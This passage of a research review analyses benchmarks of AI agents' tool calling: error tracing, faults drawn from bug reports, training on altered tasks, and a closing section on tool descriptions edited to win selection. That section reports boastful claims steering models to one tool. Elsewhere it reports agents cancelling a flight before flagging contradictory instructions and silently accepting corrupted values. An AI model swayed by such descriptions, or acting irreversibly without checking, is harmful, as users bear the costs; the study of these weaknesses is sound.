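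For at least one model, the output tests are harder even when the outputs are undamaged. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 12 of the 48 unaltered tasks in the output format and at most one in each of the other formats. It was one of the best models with altered interfaces, scoring 0.958, and the worst with damaged outputs, scoring 0.319.

### From the visible error to its source

The scorer follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. It checks whether the model wrote a call, whether the format is valid, whether the tool exists and is the right one, whether the required arguments are present and correct, and whether the call produced the right result. It uses these checks to label the visible error. For each group of prompt changes, it also has one list of errors that the change should cause directly and another of errors that may follow from them. If the visible error is on the second list,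 the scorer traces it back to the earliest stage that could have caused it.

Suppose an interface change gives the two travel tools nearly identical descriptions, and the model calls `estimate_travel_time` for the trip to the expo. The tool returns 22 minutes and no route, so the visible error is a wrong result. The scorer first checks the arguments, which match the reference. It then finds that the tool doesn't match, so it records function selection as the source of the error. For the calendar assistant, the same procedure would trace the missing `new_date` back to the choice of `create_event`.

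The paper's description of these rules is not entirely consistent. It lists the tool check before the argument checks, so a scorer that stopped at the first failed check would catch every wrong tool there and have nothing left to trace. But the paper's own example starts from a wrong argument and traces it back to a wrong tool, so the order of the checks can't be the whole rule.

| | Altered interface | Altered request |
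|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 247 | 917 |
| Source is the wrong tool | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| Source differs from the visible error | 35.2% | 10.8% |

The last row shows how much the main result depends on tracing. Even if every reassigned error had been something else, choosing the wrong tool would still account for at least 54% of interface failures and 79% of request failures. The finding for requests is therefore fairly safe, but the exact figure for interfaces depends more on the tracing rules.

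Tracing is less convincing for runtime faults. The source differed from the visible error in 64% of failures involving these faults. Zheng and colleagues say this is because runtime feedback can expose earlier mistakes in selection or arguments. But they also give "runtime failure" as the source of 97.6% of failures involving these faults, so very few can have started with an earlier mistake.

Zheng and colleagues tested the labels by checking whether correcting the supposed source would have rescued the run. It would have in 71 of 98 failures, but 48 of those had only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 failures with a chain of errors are a better test, and correcting the source rescued 23 of them. The other 22 failures had several independent errors, and no single correction rescued any of them. Human annotators agreed with the scorer about the source in 81% of 86 comparable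 records, and in about 74% of 30 cases that the researchers chose for their ambiguity.

### Why the wrong tool?

These results seem to conflict with the IBM paraphrase test, where reworded requests mostly produced mismatched argument values and rarely led to the wrong function. But the IBM paraphrases were meant to preserve meaning, while many of the altered requests in ToolRobustBench add a second goal, a distraction or a contradiction, and the tool list often contains a tool similar to the right one. If a user who wants a route also mentions being in a hurry, `estimate_travel_time` becomes a more plausible choice. Distracting context was the most damaging of the four request changes. ToolRobustBench's arguments are also short fixed values such as "metro", which leave little room for mismatches like "Miami, FL".

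Interface changes did less harm than the renaming experiments might suggest. Success was 0.930 with altered names and 0.927 with vaguer descriptions, which implies about 0.90 when similar tools looked more alike. A third of these changes barely disguised the tool, so the averages overstate how well an assistant would do with truly cryptic names.

A false description may do more harm than a vague one. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the tools available to agents working on long professional and office tasks. With the model Hunyuan-3-High, false descriptions lowered the success rate by 21 points, compared with about 5 for removing a tool or adding a nonexistent one. They suggest that a false description is harder to notice because the tool still runs and returns no error. The samples were small, though, and the 21-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19.

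Labelling a failure "wrong tool" doesn't explain why the model chose that tool. To find out, Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted six types of decoy tool, each designed to expose a different weakness. One type has an outdated version number, for example, and another needs an argument that the agent can't supply. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, a decoy described as having research-grade power, instead of `convert_units`.

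Such exaggerated descriptions misled the six commercially hosted models in 22% of the tasks that included them. Decoys that concealed a login requirement misled them in 9%, and the other four types did so in less than 3% each. Most of the types misled two small open models fairly often. For a developer using a strong model, exaggerated tool descriptions are therefore a greater concern than outdated duplicates.

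### Two repairs

Zheng and colleagues also used the labels to choose repairs, which they tested on GPT-5.4-mini. For 30 tasks with altered interfaces, they put an explicit alias next to each altered tool name. Success rose from 21 of 30 to 30 of 30, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Adding a readable alias largely undoes the damage because it restores the information lost when the name was altered. It doesn't make the model better at handling cryptic names, but it still helps developers who can add a clear second name to an internal tool's schema when they can't rename the tool.

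Aliases may help less when two tools have clear names and similar purposes. Lee and colleagues' renaming method prevented most made-up tool names, but it reduced confusion between tools with similar functions by only 24% in Llama3.1-8B.

The other repair targeted arguments. On 30 tasks with altered requests, Zheng and colleagues told the model to reason step by step about how to fill in each parameter. It succeeded on 21 tasks both with and without this instruction. They conclude that help with arguments can't fix a mistake in function selection, which fits the labels. But the prompt might have been ineffective for another reason, and a test with only nine failures could miss a small benefit. They don't report trying to improve function selection on altered requests, for example by showing the model only the right tool. That test would have been more informative, because a large improvement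 would have confirmed the diagnosis directly.

### Two changes at once

Real inputs can have more than one problem, so Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes at medium and heavy strength. Each model attempted 16 tasks for each pair at each strength, for a total of 1,120 runs across all models. Combining two changes usually reduced success more than the more damaging change did alone.

That is what we should expect even if the two changes have nothing to do with each other. A run has to survive both, so if their effects are independent, its chance of success is the product of the two separate rates:

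$$P(\text{success with both}) = P(\text{success with first}) \times P(\text{success with second})$$

The last column below applies this to the average scores. It is only a rough estimate, because multiplying averages is not quite the same as averaging the products for each model and pair.

| Strength | More damaging change alone | Other change alone | Both together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
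| Medium | 0.621 | 0.887 | 0.448 | 0.55 |
| Heavy | 0.292 | 0.722 | 0.200 | 0.21 |

At medium strength, the combinations lower the score by about ten points more than independent effects would. At heavy strength, independent effects would produce almost the whole loss. The evidence that the changes make each other worse is therefore weaker than it seems when the combinations are compared with the more damaging change alone.

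The largest extra losses came from pairing competing answers in the tool's output with either similar-looking tools or a contradictory request. Only one of the five pairs changed only the text that the model reads before it writes the call, combining vaguer tool descriptions with distracting context in the request. At heavy strength, success on this pair was 11 points higher than with the more damaging change alone. Adding a second problem surely didn't help the models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that very low scores or more obvious cues can produce such reversals, and the small number of tasks may also be responsible. These results are therefore weak evidence of how schema and request problems combine.

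The researchers also left out pairs on which almost every run failed, since these couldn't be used to tell models apart. The averages could therefore understate how badly some combinations affect tool calls.

### When there may be no right answer

Each altered task keeps a fixed reference answer, which is fair only if the model can still work out that answer. The problem is clearest with the missing-evidence change, which removes some fields from a tool's output. Average success under this change was 0.142, the lowest of the 14 changes.

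Zheng and colleagues had a person examine 60 of these damaged outputs and judge whether the original answer was recoverable.

| Strength | Fully or partly recoverable by a person | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

They conclude that unrecoverable tasks don't explain the low scores, and for the light versions this is clearly right. However, 13 of the 20 heavy outputs didn't contain even part of the answer. The person found 68% of all the outputs at least partly recoverable, which is a generous standard because the benchmark gives no credit for a partial answer. A perfect score was therefore probably impossible, but the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 28%, so much of the gap is still a real weakness.

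The paper reports no similar check for vague and contradictory requests, which matter more for selection and arguments. Vague requests are designed to leave some way to recover the missing detail, and contradictory ones have a designated main goal. Some contradictions are easy to resolve, as when a user corrects an earlier instruction. But if someone writes "Move my budget review to 3 pm, and keep it before noon," no value of `new_time` is right, and a good assistant would ask which instruction they meant.

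*AgentAbstain* requires the agent to ask or refuse when a request is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, whereas ToolRobustBench would mark it down for asking first. The 17 models it tested handled 90% of the consistent requests correctly, but held back on only 41% of the contradictory versions. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

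This probably didn't affect the scores much, because the models in ToolRobustBench rarely declined to write a call. A larger uncertainty is that some tool choices marked wrong may have been reasonable readings of a muddled request. That could matter most for the heavy versions, which account for most of the request failures.

AgentPerturb avoids part of this problem. When it removes information that the agent needs, a simulated user will supply that information, but only if the agent asks, and the final answer counts only if the agent asked. On Toolathlon, one of its two sets of tasks, removing information from the user's request was by far the most damaging of 12 kinds of change, even though the agent could ask for what was missing.

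### Beyond a single call

The 15,456 records all come from 48 short tasks, so one awkward tool can affect many scores. `filter_items` alone accounts for 10 of the 28 failures on unaltered tasks. The local tools have no logins, rate limits or lasting side effects, and no task requires passing one tool's output to another. Zheng and colleagues expect their broad conclusions to hold for live services, but not the exact success rates.

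Choosing the wrong tool seems to account for a smaller share of failures in longer tasks. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents*, five agents attempted 427 realistic tasks from *MCP-Atlas* (2026) with only the correct tools available. This improved results only modestly, which suggests that tool choice was not the main cause of failure. The agents still stopped too early, wrote poor queries or misused what they found. The analysis of about 6,900 failures in *MCP-Atlas* classifies only 36.7% as tool-related. Most of the others involved misunderstanding the task, stopping before there was enough evidence or combining the results badly.

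*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives some support to the finding that bad tool outputs do more harm than bad requests. It added noise to customer service tasks while trying to keep them solvable. GPT-5.2's success fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with noisy requests and to 0.61 with noisy tool outputs. On a second benchmark, though, its score was 0.45 with either kind of noise, and several other models also showed little difference.

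Finding the first mistake is much harder in a long run than in a single call. ToolRobustBench has a reference answer for every stage and a record of where the change entered. An ordinary failed run has neither, and it may contain dozens of steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from multi-agent systems and had people mark the decisive error in each. Their best automatic method found the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

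*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 52.7% on the same collection. It defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, and its method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and the final count was wrong by one. Because the retrieved ranking was correct, the method traced the wrong count to the second agent's misreading.

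Agents rarely do this kind of checking themselves. Xu and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 13 tasks that it had completed before a change to its input. In 13 of the runs, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. In 27, its output never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it never raised the possibility that its instructions, context or tools had been altered.

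## Faults taken from deployed software, and training on them

In most of these experiments, researchers based the altered tasks on their own ideas about what might go wrong. For AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues derived 22 kinds of change from bug reports about agent software and from published studies, then tested 21 models. On average, misleading tool labels lowered accuracy by about 40 points, runtime errors by about 30, and noisy text by less than 5. The two largest losses depend heavily on which responses the benchmark counts as correct.

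### From bug reports to test tasks

The benchmark has 199 seed tasks from five older test sets, including 74 from API-Bank, 32 from BFCL and 21 from RoTBench. Applying each change to the tasks it suits gives 3,522 altered tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, calls the benchmark RobustBench-TC.

| Group | A bug report behind it | What the model faces |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy text (4 kinds) | A user's typo ended up in a made-up tool name and crashed the program | Typos or paraphrases in the request, or reworded descriptions of tools and parameters |
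| Duplicate or similar tools (6 kinds) | Two servers offered tools with the same name, and the agent software hung | A list with `AddAgenda` in it twice, once with missing or wrong details |
| Misleading names and labels (6 kinds) | A misleading description hid the fact that a filter returned every record | A rival tool with a name such as `AddAgenda_Budget`, and descriptions that mention cost or speed |
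| Runtime errors (6 kinds) | A program had no default time limit, so agents could wait forever | An error in reply to the first call, then one more turn |

The bug reports show that such faults happen, but not how often. Some involve no mistake by a model. For example, the software hung when two tools had the same name, and a better model would not have prevented that. None of the reports behind the label group concerns a tool's price or response time. The closest is about a flight search that was described as returning direct flights but returned flights with a stop. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for four of the 22 kinds is indirect.

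### Uneven losses

This table shows the losses in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the models' individual scores, and the last column gives 95% confidence intervals for OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the test.

| Group | Average loss | Range across models | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | 3 | 1 to 5 | 5 ± 7 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 15 | −1 to 20 | 16 ± 7 |
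| Misleading names and labels | 41 | 32 to 51 | 33 ± 7 |
| Runtime errors | 29 | 17 to 58 | 28 ± 7 |

The intervals are wide because there are only 199 seed tasks. Misleading labels could lower o4-mini's score by 25 to 40 points, and the difference between this drop and the one from runtime errors could easily be chance. The intervals seem to treat the original and altered tasks as unrelated samples. Comparing each task with its altered version would probably be more precise.

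Typos lowered scores by more than the low average for noisy text. All 21 models did worse with typos in the request, by 3 to 13 points and by 8 on average. Paraphrasing the requests lowered scores by about 2 points, much less than in the IBM test, and rewording the descriptions lowered them by less than 1. Some of the typos may be unfair. The model that added them had instructions to leave names alone, but in one task it changed a doctor's name to "Dr. Smmith", so a model that copied the name as written would fail. A second model checked 50 of the misspelled requests and found only this one seriously ambiguous, so such cases probably explain little of the loss.

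### Two tools with one name

In five of the six duplicate tests, the list contains two tools with exactly the same name. The second copy might have the right description but no parameters, or the wrong parameters and no description. A call to `AddAgenda` doesn't show which copy the model followed, so the scorer can detect the wrong choice only from the call's arguments. These five tests therefore mainly measure argument filling. An application could avoid the problem by adding the server's name to each tool's name before the model reads the list.

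Models scored about 17 points lower with same-name tools and 9 points lower with the sixth kind, which adds similar tools with different names. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 51 of the 199 tasks in the clean score come from a test set called ToolEyes, which Zhou and colleagues left out of the same-name and label tests. The ToolEyes tasks may well be easier, because the scorer checks only the function name on them but also checks arguments on the others.

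One of the 3-billion-parameter models got 127 of the 199 original tasks right, or 64%. If 41 of those 127 were among the 51 ToolEyes tasks, it got only 58% of the other tasks right. Its drops in accuracy from same-name tools and misleading labels would then each be about six points smaller than reported.

MUA-RL-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for tool use, oddly scored higher on four of the five same-name tests than on the original tasks. A different mix of tasks could explain this too, though Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools helped the largest models tell the options apart.

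### When is the cheaper tool the wrong one?

The label tests, which each add a competing tool alongside the correct one, produced the largest loss. In four of the six kinds of label test, the user also asks for the cheapest or quickest option, but the original tool is still the correct answer. The competing tool has `_Budget` or `_Fast` in its name in two of these four, and a neutral ending such as `_1` in the other two.

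Suppose the calendar user asks for the cheapest way to move the budget review. According to their descriptions, `reschedule_event` costs one cent and `reschedule_event_Budget` costs five. A model that picks the second tool makes a real mistake because it relies on the name over the description. Zhou and colleagues report that the most common failure was choosing a tool whose name suggested efficiency although its description listed a higher cost.

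Choosing `reschedule_event_Budget` would be a sensible reading of the request, though, if the descriptions gave no costs, or if the description of `reschedule_event` contained a false claim that it was expensive, since the model has no other way to find out the price. It is not entirely clear from the paper which situation the models faced. Its list of changes places the misleading description on the correct tool, and its examples include only the tools' names.

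Comparing the two kinds of ending avoids some of this doubt, because both have the same number of tasks and the same clean score. Models lost about 36 points when the rival's name suggested it was cheap or fast, and 26 when the ending was neutral. The suggestive names therefore seem to account for about 10 points of the loss, even though nobody had tuned them to attract the model, as a competitor might tune a description. Much of the remaining loss seems to come from guessing. A model that ignored the descriptions and picked one of the two tools at random would lose half of its correct answers, or about 33 points.

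The scoring of the last two kinds is much harder to defend, because the new tool has an abbreviated name and the benchmark counts only that tool as correct. In one example, the user asks, "What is the capital of Brazil?" The list contains `country_info.capital`, which was correct in the original task, and the new `cou_info.cap`. A model that chooses `country_info.capital` gets no credit.

Zhou and colleagues call this name bias, because the model could have identified the abbreviated tool from its description. But the user didn't ask for a cheap or fast tool, and nothing in the example suggests that `country_info.capital` has stopped working. The paper's other example of this kind, a request about a gene mutation, has the same problem.

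All 21 models scored between 4% and 22% on the abbreviated kinds. Excluding those kinds reduces the average loss in this group from 41 points to 31, and o4-mini's loss from 33 to 13. The ToolEyes problem may also inflate the remaining losses. Misleading labels still substantially harm most of these models, but 40 points overestimates the harm.

### When is it right to try again?

In the runtime tests, the model writes its first call and receives an error message. It then has one more turn and earns credit only if it writes the correct call again. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter model requested a bank balance and received a timeout message. It then asked the user for an access token the user had already provided, instead of retrying the call.

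The right response depends on the error, and so do the scores. This table shows losses in percentage points.

| Error message | Average loss | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable response | 14 | 4 |
| Timeout | 15 | 9 |
| Server error | 23 | 10 |
| Response doesn't match the schema | 30 | 19 |
| Too many requests | 43 | 64 |
| Invalid or expired credentials | 49 | 61 |

If the credentials have expired, repeating the call is pointless, and a good assistant would tell the user. If a service has received too many requests, the agent should usually wait before trying again, but the test gives it no way to wait. Without these two errors, the average reported loss falls from 29 points to 21, and o4-mini's falls from 28 to 10.

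Even after a timeout, retrying can be risky because the first call may have gone through. Repeating `create_event` could add a second meeting to the calendar, and repeating an order for 150 shares could bring the total bought to 300. A careful agent would first check whether the action had happened, but the benchmark would count that check as a failure.

### Model size

Three model families in the test come in several sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent and losses in points, with intervals of about 7 points either way for the losses.

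| Model | Original tasks | All altered tasks | Loss to duplicates | Loss to labels | Loss to runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 47.9 | 16 | 40 | 23 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 47.0 | 9 | 33 | 20 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 52.7 | −1 | 40 | 22 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 47.6 | 17 | 43 | 30 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 50.8 | 12 | 51 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 44.8 | 17 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 52.9 | 14 | 46 | 25 |
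| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 52.4 | 10 | 37 | 38 |

The largest model in each family scored 3 to 8 points higher on the altered tasks than the smallest. Larger models also lost less to duplicate tools, but their losses to labels and runtime errors did not reliably shrink. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the increase in LoopTool's loss to runtime errors, from 30 to 40 points, is only just larger than chance would easily explain.

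The abbreviated names also make good models look fragile. On one of the two kinds, LoopTool-8B fell from 71.4% to 9.7% and LoopTool-32B from 77.9% to 9.0%. The larger model lost about seven points more, mostly because it started higher.

### Training on altered tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a small model more robust, using an idea from robotics called domain randomisation. A robot trained in a single simulation may fail in the real world because the lighting or friction is different. Engineers can vary these conditions at random during training, so that the real world is more likely to resemble something the robot has already met.

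Their method, ToolRL-DR, builds on ToolRL, a public recipe for training tool-calling models by reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each request. A fixed rule gives each answer up to one point for its format and up to three for the correct tool and parameters. If an answer has reward $r_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

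Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all four answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

ToolRL trains on 4,000 unaltered examples. The full version of ToolRL-DR replaces all of them with altered ones, and the mixed version replaces about half. Both versions draw on the 16 kinds of alteration that change the request or the tool list. Runtime errors appear only after a call, so neither version trains on them. All the trained models in the next table started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training each version of ToolRL-DR took about nine hours on two graphics cards.

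| | Before training | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR, mixed | ToolRL-DR, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original tasks | 0.608 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.643 |
| Accuracy, altered tasks | 0.390 | 0.404 | 0.461 | 0.463 |
| Loss to noisy text | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| Loss to duplicate or similar tools | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Loss to labels | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.364 | 0.331 |
| Loss to runtime errors | 0.237 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.231 |

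Accuracy on altered tasks rose from 0.404 with ToolRL to 0.463 with the full version, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This brought the 3-billion-parameter model close to MUA-RL-14B, which scored 0.470. Accuracy on the original tasks hardly changed.

The loss to labels fell from 0.450 to 0.331. Most of this improvement came from tasks with `_Budget` and `_Fast` endings, where accuracy rose from 20% to 46% for cost and from 20% to 39% for speed. The model may have learned to read the descriptions more carefully. If the tool with the added ending is always wrong in the training examples, as it is in these tests, the model may instead have learned to avoid added endings, which could work just as well. A test in which the `_Budget` tool is sometimes the cheaper one would show which it learned.

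An additional experiment suggests that the model mostly needs to train on label examples to improve at label tasks. After training only on noisy text and duplicate or similar tools, it got 23.0% of the label tasks right, compared with 18.8% for ToolRL. Adding label examples without enlarging the training set raised the model's score to 30.3%.

Training did not reduce the loss on duplicates, which was 0.143 with ToolRL and 0.147 with the full version. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the ability to distinguish same-name tools depends on model size, and the results for larger models support this. However, some of the apparent loss may come from leaving out the ToolEyes tasks, and training could not remove that part.

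### Why runtime errors improved

The loss from runtime errors fell from 0.315 to 0.231, although neither version of ToolRL-DR was trained on such errors. Zhou and colleagues consider this their most surprising result. Their explanation is that a model trained on awkward requests and tool lists is less likely to stop trying after an error.

The failures fit this explanation. The ToolRL model failed 808 of 1,194 runtime tasks, writing no second call in 380 and a wrong one in 428. The full version of ToolRL-DR failed 702, with no second call in about 240 and a wrong one in about 462. Compared with ToolRL, it omitted the second call in about 140 fewer tasks, succeeded in 106 more, and wrote a wrong call in about 34 more.

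But much of the gain reverses damage from the original training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 37% of the runtime tasks right before either method was applied. ToolRL lowered this to 32%, and ToolRL-DR raised it to 41%. ToolRL-DR is therefore about 9 points better than ToolRL but only about 4 points better than the starting model, and some of those 4 points could reflect better tool calling in general.

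More than two-fifths of the gain over ToolRL came from expired credentials and excessive requests, the two errors where an immediate retry is least useful. A model that always retries would do well on this benchmark but could waste time or repeat harmful actions in a real application. The ToolRL model's recovery rate also fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when the timeout could recur up to three times. Zhou and colleagues don't report this test for ToolRL-DR.

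### Other training with noise

Other researchers tried similar training in 2026 on longer tasks. The main test for one of these methods is AgentNoiseBench, from Wang and colleagues, which adds noise to users' messages and tools' results. They had a language model write the noise and adjusted its prompt to do as much harm as possible to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without making the tasks impossible:

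$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; L(A, G(x;\theta)) \quad \text{such that } G(x;\theta) \text{ is solvable}$$

Here $\theta$ is the prompt, $G(x;\theta)$ is the noisy version of a message or result $x$, and $L$ measures how much worse the reference model $A$ performs. The same prompt then generated the noise for every model.

Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% (relative) across 24 models. The most damaging faults were failed tool calls on the tool side and contradictory instructions on the user's side. Ambiguous requests did little harm. Noise in the middle of a task was usually worse than noise near the beginning or end, perhaps because the model is more confident by then and more likely to accept a bad result.

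Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They found that reasoning models sometimes mistake noise for an important clue and build a logical but wrong argument on it. Their scores favour reasoning slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Of eight models tested with and without reasoning on customer service tasks, six lost a smaller share of their accuracy to noisy tools when reasoning was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5's relative loss, for example, fell from 32% to 22%.

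Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with noisy users and tools. The model attempted each task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. Training started without noise, and the amount and difficulty of the noise increased only when the gap in success between clean and noisy attempts fell below 5 points. The method calculated advantages separately for the two groups, so an attempt didn't count as worse just because its conditions were harder.

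Adding noise to the reinforcement learning raised the success rate on noisy tasks by about 4 points for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one, averaged over six areas such as retail and travel. Both models also gained 1 to 2 points on clean tasks. Several of the same researchers built AgentNoiseBench, and training used many of the same types of noise as the test, so the gains may be smaller with unfamiliar faults.

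To see which parts of the method mattered, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested each version on food delivery tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training | Noisy tasks | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| No noise | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| Noise in some attempts, increasing difficulty | 21.5 | 22.3 |

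Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even on noisy tasks. This seems to contradict ToolRL-DR, whose full version trained only on altered examples and lost nothing on the original tasks. Task length probably explains the difference. ToolRL-DR trains on single calls with a known answer, and some of its changes, such as a reworded description, barely make the task harder. In a long task, frequent noise can make nearly every attempt fail, and the model learns very little when all its attempts fail.

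*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained with randomly failing tools tolerated low failure rates, but a rate of 10% lowered its scores on clean tests.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv et al., 2026) proposes adding disturbances to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Results from AgentRobustBench suggest that fine-tuning without disturbances can leave a model badly prepared for errors. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on clean examples recovered from only 1–4% of runtime errors, far fewer than any model trained by reinforcement learning.

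### Newer models

AgentRobustBench has a public leaderboard where other researchers can submit results, but every entry shown in the paper dates from April 2026 and belongs to a model from the original study. The strongest of those models, such as o4-mini and Qwen3-32B, came out in 2025, so the scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

Other tests suggest that newer agents cope better with runtime errors, at least when they have time to recover. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents by how much of their accuracy they keep when conditions change. The top eight kept at least 97% when tools failed, but only 84–98% when the request was reworded. These top-ranked agents aren't typical, and they can retry or find another approach over several turns, whereas AgentRobustBench scores only the turn immediately after the error. GPT-5.2's losses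 on AgentNoiseBench show that agents don't always recover, even over longer tasks.

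## Tool descriptions written to win selection

In AgentRobustBench, tool names ending in `_Budget` or `_Fast` drew models towards the wrong tool, although nobody had tuned those names to attract calls. A company that charges for each call has a reason to tune its tools' names and descriptions, and rewriting a description costs almost nothing. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description can get it more than ten times as many calls as an identical tool with the original description.

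If the two tools are identical, the user loses nothing and only the other company is harmed. But the same edits could promote a tool that costs more, works badly or collects private data.

### Two copies of one tool

The experiment, first published as *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, starts with BFCL tasks that offer a single function. The model gets two copies of that function with the same parameters, say `reschedule_event1` and `reschedule_event2`, and the researchers edit the description of one copy.

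The order of the copies strongly affects which one a model calls. When both had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first copy in 80.2% of tasks and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B correctly called the first in 76.7% and the second in none. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran each of the 258 tasks in both orders, for a total of 516 runs per edit.

The table shows the percentage of runs with a correct call to the edited copy, then to the original. The first row gives the expected percentages with no edit, calculated from the test with identical descriptions.

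| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 / 46.9 | 38.4 / 38.4 |
| Claims to be the best tool and asks for priority | 78.3 / 10.5 | 66.9 / 8.5 |
| Claims active maintenance | 79.7 / 18.6 | 47.7 / 27.1 |
| Adds usage examples | 47.3 / 41.9 | 46.7 / 29.3 |
| Claims the trust of a famous company | 55.2 / 42.2 | 39.0 / 36.8 |
| Claims 100,000 users | 57.9 / 45.0 | 38.2 / 37.8 |
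| Longer | 49.4 / 37.4 | 38.2 / 38.0 |
| Shorter | 48.4 / 47.7 | 36.2 / 39.0 |
| Professional tone | 50.6 / 45.7 | 37.4 / 38.0 |
| Casual tone | 47.7 / 43.6 | 36.6 / 38.4 |
| Adds a translation | 44.4 / 43.8 | 37.0 / 39.3 |
| Six of these combined | 75.6 / 6.2 | 69.6 / 6.2 |

Assertive claims had the largest effect of any single edit on both models. They even overcame Qwen2.5-7B's habit of choosing the first tool. Assuming the model always chose the edited copy when it was listed first, it also called that copy correctly in about 57% of the runs where it was listed second. The tool in second position otherwise received no correct calls.

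Some edits took calls from the competing tool, while others mostly added calls. When one copy's description credited Google as the developer, GPT-4.1 correctly called that copy in 66.7% of runs and the other in 46.5%, almost the same as the 46.9% the other copy would get without the edit. It correctly called at least one of them in only 78.9% of runs, so it must have called both in about 34%. Calling both copies of a weather service only wastes a little money, but calling both copies of `create_event` puts two meetings in the calendar.

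The ratios can also be misleading. With GPT-4.1, combining the six edits gave the edited copy a 12-to-1 advantage over the original, compared with 7 to 1 for the assertive claim alone, but the edited copy got slightly fewer correct calls than it did with the claim alone. The ratio rose because the original's share fell from 10.5% to 6.2%, a difference of about 22 runs.

Some successful edits are legitimate, such as adding usage examples that show a model how to call the tool. Faghih and colleagues note that MCP's own guidance recommends such examples. A claim about the number of users, by contrast, gives the model no information about how the tool works.

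Accuracy, measured as the share of runs with at least one correct call, stayed between about 75% and 81% throughout, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice that one supplier was receiving nearly all the traffic.

### Differences between models

The researchers then chose the strongest version of each kind of edit and tested ten models on 658 tasks, again in both orders. This table shows the results for four of them against the original description, in the same format as before.

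| Edit | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | ToolACE-2-8B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive claim | 87.5 / 10.6 | 83.5 / 4.4 | 65.1 / 18.9 | 87.2 / 0.0 |
| Active maintenance | 87.7 / 20.6 | 68.5 / 19.2 | 41.3 / 40.5 | 83.8 / 1.7 |
| Usage examples | 50.4 / 40.6 | 57.3 / 29.5 | 50.0 / 29.0 | 50.5 / 33.7 |
| Famous company | 61.6 / 48.0 | 45.4 / 42.6 | 41.4 / 41.6 | 76.0 / 8.8 |
| Number of users | 64.7 / 51.4 | 45.0 / 43.0 | 40.7 / 41.3 | 58.8 / 27.3 |
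| Six combined | 78.1 / 9.7 | 78.6 / 5.4 | 49.7 / 17.1 | 45.4 / 37.8 |

OpenAI's o4-mini, the only reasoning model in this table, was the easiest to influence with a single claim. It never correctly called the original when the other copy had the assertive claim, and it strongly preferred a tool that mentioned OpenAI. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but comparing a few different models can't establish that.

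The combined edit did surprisingly badly on o4-mini, where it was called correctly in 45.4% of runs, compared with 37.8% for the original. It was also weaker than the assertive claim on average across the ten models. The assertive claim was called correctly in 81.8% of runs and the original in 7.3%, while the combined edit was called correctly in 56.3% and the original in 18.3%. At most 74.6% of the runs with the combined edit had any correct call, even assuming no model called both copies, compared with at least 81.8% for the assertive claim. The overloaded description therefore seems to have caused some failed or missing calls. When the two edits were compared directly, the combined edit was ahead, but only by 38.3% to 36.8%.

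The advantage of a boastful tool description depends on what other publishers write. If they all add the same boast, nobody gains much, and every model has more text to process.

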